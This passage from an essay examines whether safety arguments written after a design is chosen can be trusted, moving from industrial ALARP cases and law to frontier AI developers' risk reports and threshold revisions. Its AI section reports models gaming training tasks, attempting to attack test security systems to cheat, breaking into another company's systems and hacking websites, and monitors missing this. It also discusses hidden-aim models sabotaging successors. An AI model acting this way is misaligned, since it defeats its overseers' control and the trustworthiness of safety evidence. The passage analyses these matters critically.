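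The reviewer should then ask who could have acted on the analysis. Rushton and Finch describe a safety report that went only to the company's health, safety and environment manager and the control room. They wondered how the company's leaders had come to accept it, and which directors had read it. Neither recipient is likely to have had the authority to buy a different plant. The directors might have seen a summary or attended the meetings, so the reviewer should ask for the board papers before concluding that nobody who could fund a change had considered the analysis.

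A reviewer can also ask which rejected option was the safest and when the company rejected it. If nobody can name the option, the team probably never ranked the options by safety. If the company rejected it before doing the analysis, the reviewer needs the reasons people gave at the time, not the ones in the final report.

A reader can also ask which assessment the decision-maker relied on. Rushton and Finch describe an operator that had assessed the frequency and consequences of accidents in five kinds of study, from an early hazard review to a full QRA, with results that were likely to conflict. They objected that an outsider could not tell which study had persuaded the operator that it had done enough, though they did not think it had to reconcile them all. An operator in that position can choose a decision first and then cite whichever study supports it.

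### A rejected train protection system

A doubtful cost-benefit analysis was not necessarily written backwards from its conclusion. An example is the analysis of Automatic Train Protection, a safety system that should have prevented the Ladbroke Grove crash, in which a train passed a red signal. Miller (2019), in *Constructing a Legally Sound Demonstration of ALARP*, reports that the railway had rejected the system before the crash, partly because the analysis put its cost at 3.1 times its benefit. With a cost of £8.9 million, that ratio implies a benefit of about £2.9 million, or 1.2 deaths prevented at the £2.45 million the analysis allowed for each.

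A reviewer would notice two of the signs. The ratio is just above 3, so the railway could justify refusing the system with a disproportion factor of 2 or 3, but not with the factor of 10 that Locke suggested for high risks to the public. The analysis also relied on average data, whereas the signal at Ladbroke Grove was unusually hard to read. It stood on a curve, a low bridge hid it until a train was very close, and electrification work on another track partly blocked the view. Miller doubts that anyone could have reliably quantified these features. He also argues that giving extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once would have reversed the result.

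None of this shows that the analysts worked backwards. Miller says the analysis contributed to the decision, and Lord Cullen saw some merit in the criticisms of the method but did not think they affected the overall conclusion. Miller accepts that there were sound arguments on other grounds, including the system's reliability and the existence of an alternative, which the railway later chose. He adds that the 31 deaths would have justified spending £76 million, but a reviewer should set that aside as hindsight. We lack evidence about whether anyone would have fitted the system if the ratio had come out at 1.

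### A constructed file

In an invented example, a company building a refrigerated warehouse has three options. It could pipe ammonia, which is toxic, through the whole store, keep the ammonia in a separate plant room and use cold brine in the store, or use carbon dioxide, which can suffocate people if it leaks. The demonstration, dated 14 September, uses a 25-year life, a value of £2 million per death prevented and a disproportion factor of 3, without discounting.

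| Option | Expected deaths per year | Benefit over piped ammonia | Extra cost | Cost ÷ benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piped ammonia (chosen) | 0.010 | – | – | – |
| Ammonia in plant room, brine in store | 0.002 | £0.4m | £1.3m | 3.25 |
| Carbon dioxide | 0.004 | £0.3m | £2.4m | 8 |

Carbon dioxide is more expensive and less safe than brine, so brine was the only serious alternative to the chosen design. It fails by £0.1 million. The reviewer asks for more documents, and the company produces them one at a time.

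| Document | What it adds | Reviewer's view |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration, 14 September | Brine only just fails the test | Undecided |
| Purchase order, 3 June | The company bought the piped ammonia system three months before the demonstration | Probably written backwards |
| Minutes, 11 April | Engineers compared all three options and preferred piped ammonia as cheap and familiar | Perhaps a late record of a real choice |
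| Quotation, 28 March | Brine would have cost only £0.9m extra; the other £0.4m is for cancelling the June order and redrawing the building | The September argument was not available in April |
| Email, 20 March | The project director promised the customer the same system as last time | Very probably written backwards |

At the quoted £0.9 million, the ratio is 2.25, and the company should have chosen brine in April. A reviewer who read only the minutes would have missed this and cleared the company. The email suggests that the April meeting could not have changed anything. The promise would be much weaker evidence if the director had written again on 21 March to tell the customer that the choice depended on the engineers' comparison.

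The reviewer now has two findings, and the second is easier to prove. To show that the company wrote its argument backwards, the reviewer must establish what several people intended in March. Showing that piped ammonia failed the company's own test in April takes only a quotation and a division, so a regulator can pursue that finding without proving the first. The company may reply that brine now costs £1.3 million, but it is unsettled whether the company can count the cost of its own delay. Even if it can, that figure exceeds the limit by only 8 percent, far less than the likely error in the estimates.

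### How far to trust the verdict

Reviewers can misread honest documents. In another case from Rushton and Finch, a regulator reasonably but wrongly inferred that a chemical plant prevented explosions by keeping its fuel too concentrated to burn, and asked why the company did not class the fuel monitor as safety equipment. The company replied that it relied on keeping the oxygen too low for combustion, and did class the oxygen monitor as safety equipment. Reviewers should therefore raise a suspicion with the company before recording it as a finding.

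A risk estimate that suits the project is poor evidence that the analyst set out to justify the chosen design. Miller cites a controlled study, sponsored by HSE, in which consultants' risk predictions varied by a factor of 10,000. With that much variation, an honest analyst can easily arrive at the answer the project wanted. Miller would abandon such predictions in favour of reasoned argument, but a reasoned argument is at least as easy to write backwards as a calculation.

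Like HSE's research on pitfalls, ONR's list of warning signs comes from problems that inspectors had already noticed. The list cannot show how many backward demonstrations inspectors accepted, or how many honest ones they would wrongly suspect. Researchers could measure both by giving reviewers a set of files whose history the researchers already know, and counting the hits and false alarms.

False alarms could easily outnumber hits. Suppose that one demonstration in ten is backward, and that a reviewer working from the finished document suspects 80 percent of the backward ones and 20 percent of the honest ones. The share of suspected demonstrations that really are backward is

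(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 31 percent.

More than two-thirds of the suspected companies would be innocent, so the signs would justify asking for the purchase order but not accusing a company before seeing it.

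## When a justification written afterwards can still be sound

An ALARP argument may still be right even if a company worked it out in September, after ordering its equipment in June. If a safer option would have cost fifty times its benefit, it was not reasonably practicable in June, and a correct calculation will show this whenever it is done. The order of the paperwork also makes no difference to how safe the plant is for the people who live beside it.

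A justification written afterwards can also be based on better evidence. During concept selection, engineers work from sketches and typical failure rates, but once the plant is built they have final drawings, test results and the prices the company paid.

### Discovery and justification

*Experience and Prediction* (1938), by the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach, contains a well-known defence of arguments that come after the idea they support. Reichenbach separated the context of discovery, which is how someone arrives at an idea, from the context of justification, which is how they defend it to others. Real thinking is vague and skips steps, so a mathematician who has found a theorem publishes an orderly proof instead of a record of how they found it. Reichenbach called the orderly version a rational reconstruction, and did not consider it a flaw that nobody's thoughts had followed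 it exactly.

The structure of benzene came to a chemist in a dream. Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, use this case to illustrate the view that an idea's origin is irrelevant if its author can defend it to other experts.

Reichenbach held that a reconstruction must correspond to the original thinker's actual thinking. Aufrecht (2018), in *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts*, points out that a reconstruction may therefore contain that thinker's logical errors, and that criticizing them is a separate task. By this standard, a safety engineer who writes up a team's comparison of heating fluids may put the steps in order and leave out the dead ends. If the engineer fills a gap with a reason that nobody on the team had, that part is a new argument. It may be better than the old one, but the engineer should date it and label it as new.

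Reichenbach also gave companies no reason to put off the justification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, philosophers do not usually assume that someone fully develops a theory before testing it. Engineers can likewise test a design while they are still drawing it.

An ALARP demonstration often makes one claim about the plant and another about how its design was chosen, and the two need different evidence. An argument written after the design was chosen can prove that mineral oil is the safest practicable fluid. But the statement "We chose mineral oil after comparing it with steam and water" is false if nobody made that comparison, even if oil is the safest option.

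### What approval is worth to a reader

Readers need to know when a company wrote its argument only because they can't check every figure or think of every option the company left out. ONR's inspectors examine only a sample of a safety case, and a company's directors may read only the summary, so they have to rely partly on the process that produced the document.

Suppose a reader thinks a design has a 70 percent chance of being ALARP before anyone assesses it. The company's process approves 95 percent of good designs but also 90 percent of bad ones. After approval, the probability that the design is ALARP is

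(0.7 × 0.95) ÷ (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.90) = 71 percent.

The approval has added about one percentage point. Now suppose a stricter process approves 90 percent of good designs and 30 percent of bad ones:

(0.7 × 0.90) ÷ (0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.30) = 87.5 percent.

The stricter process rejects more good designs, but its approval is much stronger evidence that a design is good. It is three times as likely to approve a good design as a bad one, while the lenient process is only 1.06 times as likely. The lenient process is an example of what Rae and Alexander called probative blindness.

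The timing of a review matters because it affects the share of bad designs that pass. After the design freeze, rejecting a design means rework and delay, so the people in charge have a strong motive to approve it. But an early review can be just as lenient if a director has already promised the design to a customer, and a late one can be strict if the reviewers have the authority to stop the project.

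A reader can also make up for a lenient process by getting an independent check. Suppose an outside engineer finds a serious fault in half of bad designs and never raises a false alarm. If the lenient process approves a design and the engineer finds nothing, the probability that the design is ALARP rises from 71 to 83 percent. Most of the reader's confidence then comes from the engineer, and it matters much less when the company wrote its justification.

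### Reconstruction and rationalization

Schwitzgebel and Ellis accept that it is often reasonable to look for arguments after reaching a conclusion. They use the word "rationalization" only for cases in which something irrelevant to the truth, such as self-interest, makes a person favour a conclusion and then biases the search for reasons. The person leaves that factor out of the resulting argument.

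In their example, Dana gets a $20 bill in change instead of a $1 bill. Dana decides that the newspaper seller is a fool, that last week's papers were wet, and that everyone keeps extra change. If a stranger had kept the money, Dana would have thought it plainly wrong.

They suggest two tests for rationalization. The first is whether the person would have been just as confident without these reasons, because they would have found others or held the view without any. The second is whether the reasons would have seemed good enough to someone who did not want the conclusion. Neither test is conclusive, since a biased person sometimes comes across an excellent argument.

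A preference is not always a bias in this sense. Engineers who favour submersible pumps because they have seen fires in pump rooms have a relevant reason, but those who favour them because the order has already gone out do not.

Bias can affect the criteria as well as the facts. Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe an experiment by Hodson, Dovidio and Gaertner in which people assessed college applicants who had either strong test scores and mediocre school records or the reverse. Participants who scored high on a measure of prejudice tended to give more weight to whichever qualification a Black applicant lacked. A project team can bias a scoring table in the same way if it sets the weights after seeing the marks.

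Expertise seems to give little protection against rationalisation. In the studies that Schwitzgebel and Ellis review, professional philosophers were at least as likely as other people to endorse general principles that fitted judgements the experimenters had manipulated. People also tend to see less bias in themselves than in others, so asking the engineers whether they were objective is of little use.

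The defence based on benzene depends on experts rejecting a bad argument whatever its origin. Schwitzgebel and Ellis doubt that they will when quality is hard to judge and people's biases favour the same conclusions. ALARP arguments often meet both conditions, because estimates of accident frequency may be wrong by a factor of ten and nearly everyone on a project wants it to finish on time.

Rationalization also makes criticism less effective. If a reviewer shows that a rejected option is cheaper than the company thought, the company may object that its staff have never used the equipment, and then that the supplier is unreliable. Each objection might be fair, but answering them won't change the decision if the real reason for it is a promise to the customer.

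People can still move from a bad reason to a good one, which Schwitzgebel and Ellis call basis shifting. A team might copy its heating fluid from the last project and later make a proper comparison that happens to favour the same fluid. The team's choice now has a sound basis if it would switch fluids were the comparison to turn out wrong.

### Whether rationalization can be useful

In *Rationalization is rational* (2020), the psychologist Fiery Cushman argues that rationalization can be useful. He defines it as inventing, after an action, the beliefs and desires that would have made the action sensible. He thinks this can be useful because instincts, habits and social norms contain information that people have never put into words. For example, an infant might pull back from a ledge by instinct, then explain its action by concluding, correctly, that heights are dangerous.

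A company may always put its control rooms 60 metres from its compressors without anyone remembering why. An engineer who has to justify the distance may work out that it protects the operators from an explosion, and will then know not to let anyone build a workshop in the gap.

Cushman's argument depends on the habit having a good origin, usually because experience has removed the bad habits. That is plausible for ladders and handrails, since people soon notice falls. It is much less plausible for major accidents, because a company can follow a dangerous habit for decades without having one. The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case took this kind of false comfort from the fleet's 30 years of flying.

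Other researchers disputed the theory in replies to the article. Ellis and Schwitzgebel objected that Cushman had left out the most common and most harmful kind of rationalization, in which people like Dana talk themselves into something before they do it. Altay and Mercier (2020) thought that rationalizations serve to protect people's reputations, and saw no evidence that they improve decisions. *Hard domains, biased rationalizations, and unanswered empirical questions* (2020) argues that any benefit depends on the subject and is unlikely in many important ones.

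Dahl and Waltzer questioned how often people rationalize. In one experiment that Cushman cited, researchers tricked people into believing they had chosen one holiday destination over another, and their rating of that destination rose by only 0.08 points on a six-point scale. Cushman replied that people had little to learn from a choice the experimenters had made at random. He also distinguished self-serving rationalization, which he agreed leads people away from the truth, from a self-benefitting kind that improves later reasoning. He left the question of how common the useful kind is to future experiments.

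For safety work, the exchange supports late analysis much more strongly as a way to find out what an old design feature does than as proof that the design is good enough.

### Three tests for a late argument

A justification written afterwards can explain a design choice only if its reasons were available when the choice was made. A test run in August, for example, cannot explain a choice made in May. But a reason can be available without anyone using it. The flammability of mineral oil is in every handbook, but the team may not have looked it up. The reviewer therefore also needs some evidence from the time that the team considered the reason.

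One way to test whether the argument could have come out the other way is to give a second analyst the same data and method and ask for the best possible case for the rejected option. If that case is just as convincing, the method can be used to justify either design, and the original demonstration is weak evidence for the chosen one. A second analysis costs extra, so it makes sense only for important decisions.

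For a justification written afterwards to be sound, somebody must have the authority and money to act on a bad result. After construction, they might lower the operating pressure, reduce the number of people in the building or bring forward the closing date, rather than redesign the plant.

A late argument can be sound without passing all three tests. A delayed record of a real comparison needs to pass the first, and the outcome must have been undecided when the team made the comparison. A new analysis of an old choice may use reasons that nobody had at the time, but it must still be possible for the analysis to fail to support the choice, and for that failure to change something. An argument that fails every test could still be correct, but the reader should treat it as an advocate's case and check it independently.

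### Late reasons in court

In British criminal law, an employer can justify its precautions after the fact. Under section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, an accused employer must prove that it was not reasonably practicable "to do more than was in fact done". It has to show only that this is more likely than not. The section does not mention what the employer considered beforehand. An employer that never considered a guard could therefore be acquitted if an expert hired after the accident showed that the guard would have been grossly disproportionate to the risk.

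The government seems to have expected employers to do their thinking earlier. When an MP asked in February 1975 for the burden of proof to move to the prosecution, the minister Harold Walker refused, saying that defendants "will already have considered" what was practicable as part of their duty (Hansard, *HC Deb 18 February 1975 vol 886 c325W*, 1975). This expectation is close to the stricter reading of *Edwards v National Coal Board*, but Parliament did not write it into section 40.

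A successful defence under section 40 does not excuse an employer from other duties. A nuclear operator that operated without an adequate safety case would still have broken its site licence, whatever an expert could show after an accident.

Courts are stricter when they review decisions by public bodies. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the US Supreme Court considered an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission that stopped a company's managers from profiting on shares they had bought during its reorganization. The Commission had relied on earlier court decisions that did not support the order. The Court refused to uphold the order on any ground the Commission had not used. The Commission then reconsidered, reached the same result for different reasons, and won when the case returned to the Court in 1947.

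*DHS v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) concerned the government's decision to end a programme that protected people who had come to the United States as children from deportation. The Department of Homeland Security announced the decision in 2017, and a new secretary added reasons in 2018. The Supreme Court held that the department could either explain its original reasons more fully or make a new decision for new reasons. The secretary had instead defended the old decision with new reasons, so the Court would not consider them. Justice Kavanaugh objected that the rule was meant to exclude arguments invented by lawyers during a case, not explanations by the head of the department.

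English courts take a similar but less rigid approach. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1996), a council had refused to house a homeless family, and its officer later gave the court a different reason from the one in the council's letter. The Court of Appeal held that a public body may use later evidence to clarify its reasons and, in exceptional cases, to correct or add to them, but not to replace them.

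The difference arises because a court hearing a prosecution under section 40 judges for itself whether the employer could reasonably have done more, while in *Chenery* and *Regents* Congress had given the decision to an agency. A court that supplied better reasons in those cases would have been making the agency's decision for it.

The American rule does not bind private companies, but a safety regulator could adopt it. The regulator would accept a fuller account of why a company chose its design, or a new comparison if the company is prepared to act on the result. It would refuse new reasons for an old choice that the company does not intend to reconsider. The drawback is that companies would sometimes have to repeat an analysis only to reach the same answer, as the Commission did after *Chenery*.

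### Safety cases for existing systems

Britain's railways and most of its North Sea platforms were already running when the law first required safety cases for them, so those safety cases could not have influenced the basic design. It makes little sense to ask whether the original designers had the reasons now given in the safety case. A company that does not know why the designers chose a layout should say so, then assess the layout as it stands. ONR describes a safety case as taking account of past experience but "written in the present".

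The other two tests still apply in full. The early offshore safety cases partly passed them, since some operators modified or added equipment on platforms that were years old. The Nimrod safety case failed them, because its writers were not prepared to find that the aircraft was unsafe.

MOD now has a procedure for equipment that is already in service and has no safety case. The team reviews the likely risks from the top down, using accident and defect records and users' experience, and compares those risks with the precautions in place. It then records any shortfall and recommends what to do. Under the guidance, the team may conclude that the equipment is not safe enough, and the duty holder decides whether to use it.

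According to the same guidance, someone should already have identified most, and probably all, of the hazards. This is often true of equipment with a long history, but it is uncomfortably close to the belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway". A team that starts from this assumption may spend its time listing known hazards when it should be looking for new ones.

Like Haddon-Cave, ONR has also seen safety cases that describe old equipment as if it were new, with too little attention to wear or the combined effect of many small modifications. An engineer who relies on the original drawings may produce a valid argument that doesn't apply to the plant in its current state.

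Nuclear operators must also review their safety cases periodically, so even a good early demonstration is followed by later ones. A review can easily become a search for reasons to carry on, because the plant is running and people depend on it. MOD asks reviewers to try to refute the existing argument, and accepts that they may have to take equipment out of service if they succeed. It also requires a review when an owner wants to keep equipment beyond its design life.

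Extensions of this kind can defeat an otherwise honest calculation. Suppose an old plant has four years left, and a £300,000 barrier would prevent 0.01 expected deaths a year. At £2 million per death prevented, the benefit is

0.01 × 4 × £2 million = £80,000.

With a disproportion factor of 3, the limit is £240,000, so the company can reject the barrier. Four years later it extends the plant's life by another four years, repeats the calculation and rejects the barrier again. It does the same four years after that. By the end of the second extension, the plant has run for 12 years without the barrier. Over that whole period the barrier would have been worth £240,000, which gives a limit of £720,000.

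Each calculation was correct if the company really expected to close the plant on the stated date. If it thought at the first review that there was an even chance of one four-year extension, it should have counted six years instead of four. The limit would then have been £360,000, and the company would have had to build the barrier.

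## Why frontier AI developers' own risk arguments may be prone to this

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Like offshore operators, they write their own arguments that what they have built is safe enough to use. Few of them apply the ALARP test, and neither American nor European law makes them wait for a regulator to accept the argument before they release a model. The comparison therefore covers only whether a developer works out its argument early enough that it could still change what the developer does with the model.

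### What developers write

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which safeguards each dangerous capability requires. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). A system card, or model card, describes one model's test results and safeguards and usually comes out with the model. A risk report is the developer's argument about how dangerous its models are and whether its safeguards suffice.

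Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company publishes a risk report every three to six months and explains whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. This is closer to ordinary cost-benefit analysis than to ALARP, because Anthropic does not have to show that it has taken every reasonable measure. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay. Under ALARP, it would have to adopt the safeguard unless the cost were grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, regardless of what a competitor had paid.

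OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last rewritten in April 2025, sets two levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For models that reach the Critical level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. Since September 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has called for a safety case review before the company releases a model that reaches one of its critical capability levels. The company extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

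The law mostly regulates when developers disclose these documents. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules.

| Rules | What a large developer must produce | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | A model report for the EU's AI Office | By the time the model goes on sale, or up to 15 working days later if the AI Office accepts an interim report |
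| California's SB 53 | A published framework, a report on each new model, and summaries for the state of risks from internal use | Model report no later than release; summaries normally every three months |
| New York's RAISE Act | A published framework and reports of serious incidents | From January 2027; incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | An independent audit every year | Audits from 2028 |

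The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois act as the first state law to require such audits. California also requires a developer's framework to cover how the developer reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. None of the four requires a developer to write its full argument before training starts.

### Money already spent and rivals close behind

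Training a frontier model is expensive, and the developer can't fully test the model until it has paid for most of the training. Cottier and colleagues estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024) that the cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. Money already spent should not affect the decision to release, but the company now owns a valuable model that earns nothing until people use it. This puts the company under pressure to release the model, just as the owner of a finished offshore platform is under pressure to start operating it.

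One helpful difference between AI and a steel platform is that developers can add many safeguards after training. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the model to pass certain requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports. This safeguard did not require retraining Fable 5.

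Faults in what a model has learned are harder to correct. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that a check meant to remove training tasks that reward cheating missed some until after the model had trained on them. Anthropic acknowledged errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, but did not think they posed significant safety risks in a model with this level of ability. That reasoning has the form of Kelly's apologetic safety case, which excuses a known fault. It may also be correct, and the test is whether Anthropic would have retrained the model if it had concluded that the risks were significant.

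Competition gives developers more reason to avoid delay. Three leading developers released major models within 58 days in 2025: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March, OpenAI's o3 on 16 April and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on 22 May. Two of them mention their rivals in their frameworks. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if another laboratory had already released a similar one. At about the same time, there were reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. According to The Decoder, its head of preparedness, Johannes Heidecke, answered that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance".

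Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and committed it only to the first. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It now promises to delay a highly capable model mainly when it is clearly ahead of everyone else or when all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards.

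The AI blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the change broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow. Both views can be right. In practice, an unfavourable finding in Anthropic's risk reports now commits the company to less.

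### The company as author and judge

Anthropic's own experts draft its risk reports, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about it. If the argument depends heavily on rivals posing similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors, must also approve the report. When OpenAI updated its framework, it explained that an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders on whether a model is safe enough to release.

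An offshore operator in Australia also writes its own argument, but it has to persuade the regulator, NOPSEMA, and both can draw on decades of standards and past cases. AI developers have much less to draw on. Anthropic concedes that it cannot say in much detail which tests will show that a model has become too dangerous, or which safeguards will then be needed. Mythos Preview had already achieved top marks on many of the company's most objective tests, so Anthropic relied more on trends and staff opinion when it wrote the system card. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises OpenAI's rules for setting no level of assurance for safeguards, and so not committing the company to much.

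Frontier AI developers have little established practice to follow, so an honest developer has to use judgement. The same lack of practice gives a developer that has already chosen its design more room to reach the answer it wants. Readers would find it hard to tell from the finished report which kind of developer wrote it.

### Thresholds revised shortly before they were needed

A developer also chooses the criteria for judging its models, and can change them. Anthropic revised its policy four times between April and July 2026. Three of those revisions changed a danger threshold, each within about two weeks of a release or of the date a risk report applied to.

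| Revision | Threshold | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April 2026 | Automation of AI research | Mythos Preview released to partners on 7 April |
| 26 May 2026 | Help in making new biological and chemical weapons | Fable 5 released on 9 June |
| 8 July 2026 | Automation of AI research, again | Risk report describing Anthropic's models as of 15 July |

The April change shows how much the wording can matter. The February policy spoke of AI compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic noticed, after readers raised it, that this could mean doubling either the productivity of researchers or the overall pace of AI progress, and chose the second. Suppose that computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, so that the effective scale of AI training grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, which is

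9 × 9 = 81 times.

Doubling researchers' output would not necessarily produce anything like that, so the second reading sets a higher threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview did not reach it. The model had improved faster than the previous trend, but Anthropic attributed the gains to human research, and was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. Its most direct evidence was interviews with the researchers involved, which it could not substantiate in public.

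In July Anthropic added that the threshold would not count as crossed if progress stayed level or slowed, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The company explained that it wanted to detect runaway acceleration, and that a level or slowing trend might simply continue.

Earlier revisions fit the same pattern. In October 2024 Anthropic decided that reaching its original threshold for autonomous replication would no longer automatically trigger stricter safeguards. On 14 May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its stricter security standard must protect against. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to. Anthropic argued that misuse of these models was more likely to come from users who tricked them into answering than from thieves, and that few employees could steal a model.

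A developer could produce dates like these by bending its criteria to suit a model, or by discovering the flaws in a definition only when it tried to apply it, as most people do. The dates resemble those of a project team that sets the weights in a scoring table after seeing the marks. They are a reason to ask whether each model would have passed under the old wording, but they don't prove that it would have failed.

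The blogger thezvi (2026) argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that developers should honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing should not count, because they will be tempted to rationalize when rushing towards a release. He would allow changes to the threshold on good evidence, but would set a much higher bar for changes made while a decision is pending. He also thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made mostly good decisions about what to release.

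### Internal use before the report

Developers usually use a new model internally before selling it. Anthropic began widespread internal use of an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and published its assessment of the model 42 days later, on 7 April. The February risk report discussed no model more capable than the older Claude Opus 4.6. The policy then in force required the report to cover an internal model only if Anthropic had determined that the model posed significant extra risk, and the company may not have decided whether it did by the first day of use.

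The gap matters because Anthropic expects one kind of harm to arise mainly inside AI companies. A model with hidden aims could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. For that hazard, operation begins with internal use, so an argument published at release comes six weeks after operation has begun.

Anthropic held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely, the first time it had done so. The company now promises an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. This is a real deadline, but the 30 days begin only once Anthropic itself has made that determination.

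### Dates for five models

| Model | Internal use | Release | Risk document | Framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Unknown | 25 March 2025, as an experimental version | Model card in mid-April 2025 | Revised February 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Unknown | 22 May 2025 | System card the same day; sabotage report in October | Revised 14 May 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Unknown | 5 February 2026 | System card the same day; sabotage report on 10 February | Rewritten 24 February 2026 |
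| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026, to selected partners | System card and risk update the same day | Rewritten 24 February; revised 2 April 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | In training and testing before 7 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | Safety overview the same day | Revision promised on 18 August 2026 |

Google's delay is the clearest case of a developer publishing a document after releasing the model to the public. Google told TechCrunch in April 2025 that it considered the March version experimental, that it had tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a model card when the model became generally available. The card may therefore have described work done before the release, but outsiders could not check whether it did.

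For the other models, publication on the day of release does little to show whether the developer spent weeks acting on its results or assembled them after choosing a launch date. Anthropic rewrote its policy on the day it began using Mythos Preview, and that timing is similarly ambiguous. A complete rewrite takes longer than a day, so the model's first results cannot have prompted all of it, but staff could already see during training that the model would be unusually capable.

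### Assessments that changed a decision

Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview is also good evidence against the suspicion that developers only defend decisions they have already made. Anthropic found that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Largely for that reason, the company decided against a general release and gave access only to partners who would use the model for cyber defence. It notes that its policy did not require this, so the case is reassuring about Anthropic's judgement but not about how strongly its rules constrain it.

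OpenAI's handling of Astra is stronger evidence, because the company's precautions delayed training and required more computing power. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused one stage of training on its latest models for two weeks, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also determined on 7 August that Astra, which had played no part in the break-in, might have reached the Critical level. It kept its largest planned training run on hold and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with software tools. It estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing needed for the work being monitored.

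OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get its most advanced cyber features.

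The release came only 27 days after the first finding. On 1 September OpenAI already believed the safeguards were sufficient, while its staff were still running a new round of attacks on them. This kind of testing never really finishes, so the overlap is not suspicious in itself, but OpenAI did not say which result would have made it postpone the launch.

A developer may leave a model unreleased for reasons other than restraint. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed a more capable internal model, called Model 2, that the company did not plan to release. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it never intends to release, and that Model 2 was one of them (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). By that account, no risk assessment stopped the release.

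### Admissions of weakness

In the same report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". It also admitted that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) considered this the most serious disclosure in the report. Anthropic would have left it out if it had wanted only to reassure readers.

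The disclosure also shows how an earlier argument could have been wrong without anyone intending it. The filters were off for contractors when Anthropic wrote its February report. In another case, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times during a test, and hacked real websites on three occasions. According to thezvi, Anthropic discovered this only in a large review after the trouble at OpenAI. He asks how far one can trust an argument that monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour when monitoring had missed this. He also found several places in the report where Anthropic in effect conceded his objections but kept its conclusions.

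Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company paused the riskier training tasks on unreleased models for several weeks and built a new monitor for them. Anthropic's admissions are good evidence of candour, but the pause is better evidence that unfavourable findings can change what the company does.

### METR's reviews

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has examined several of Anthropic's risk arguments in detail. METR published the first of these examinations, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), five months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic next wrote a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, although it had concluded that its policy did not require one. It had promised such reports three months earlier because dangerous capabilities were becoming harder to rule out.

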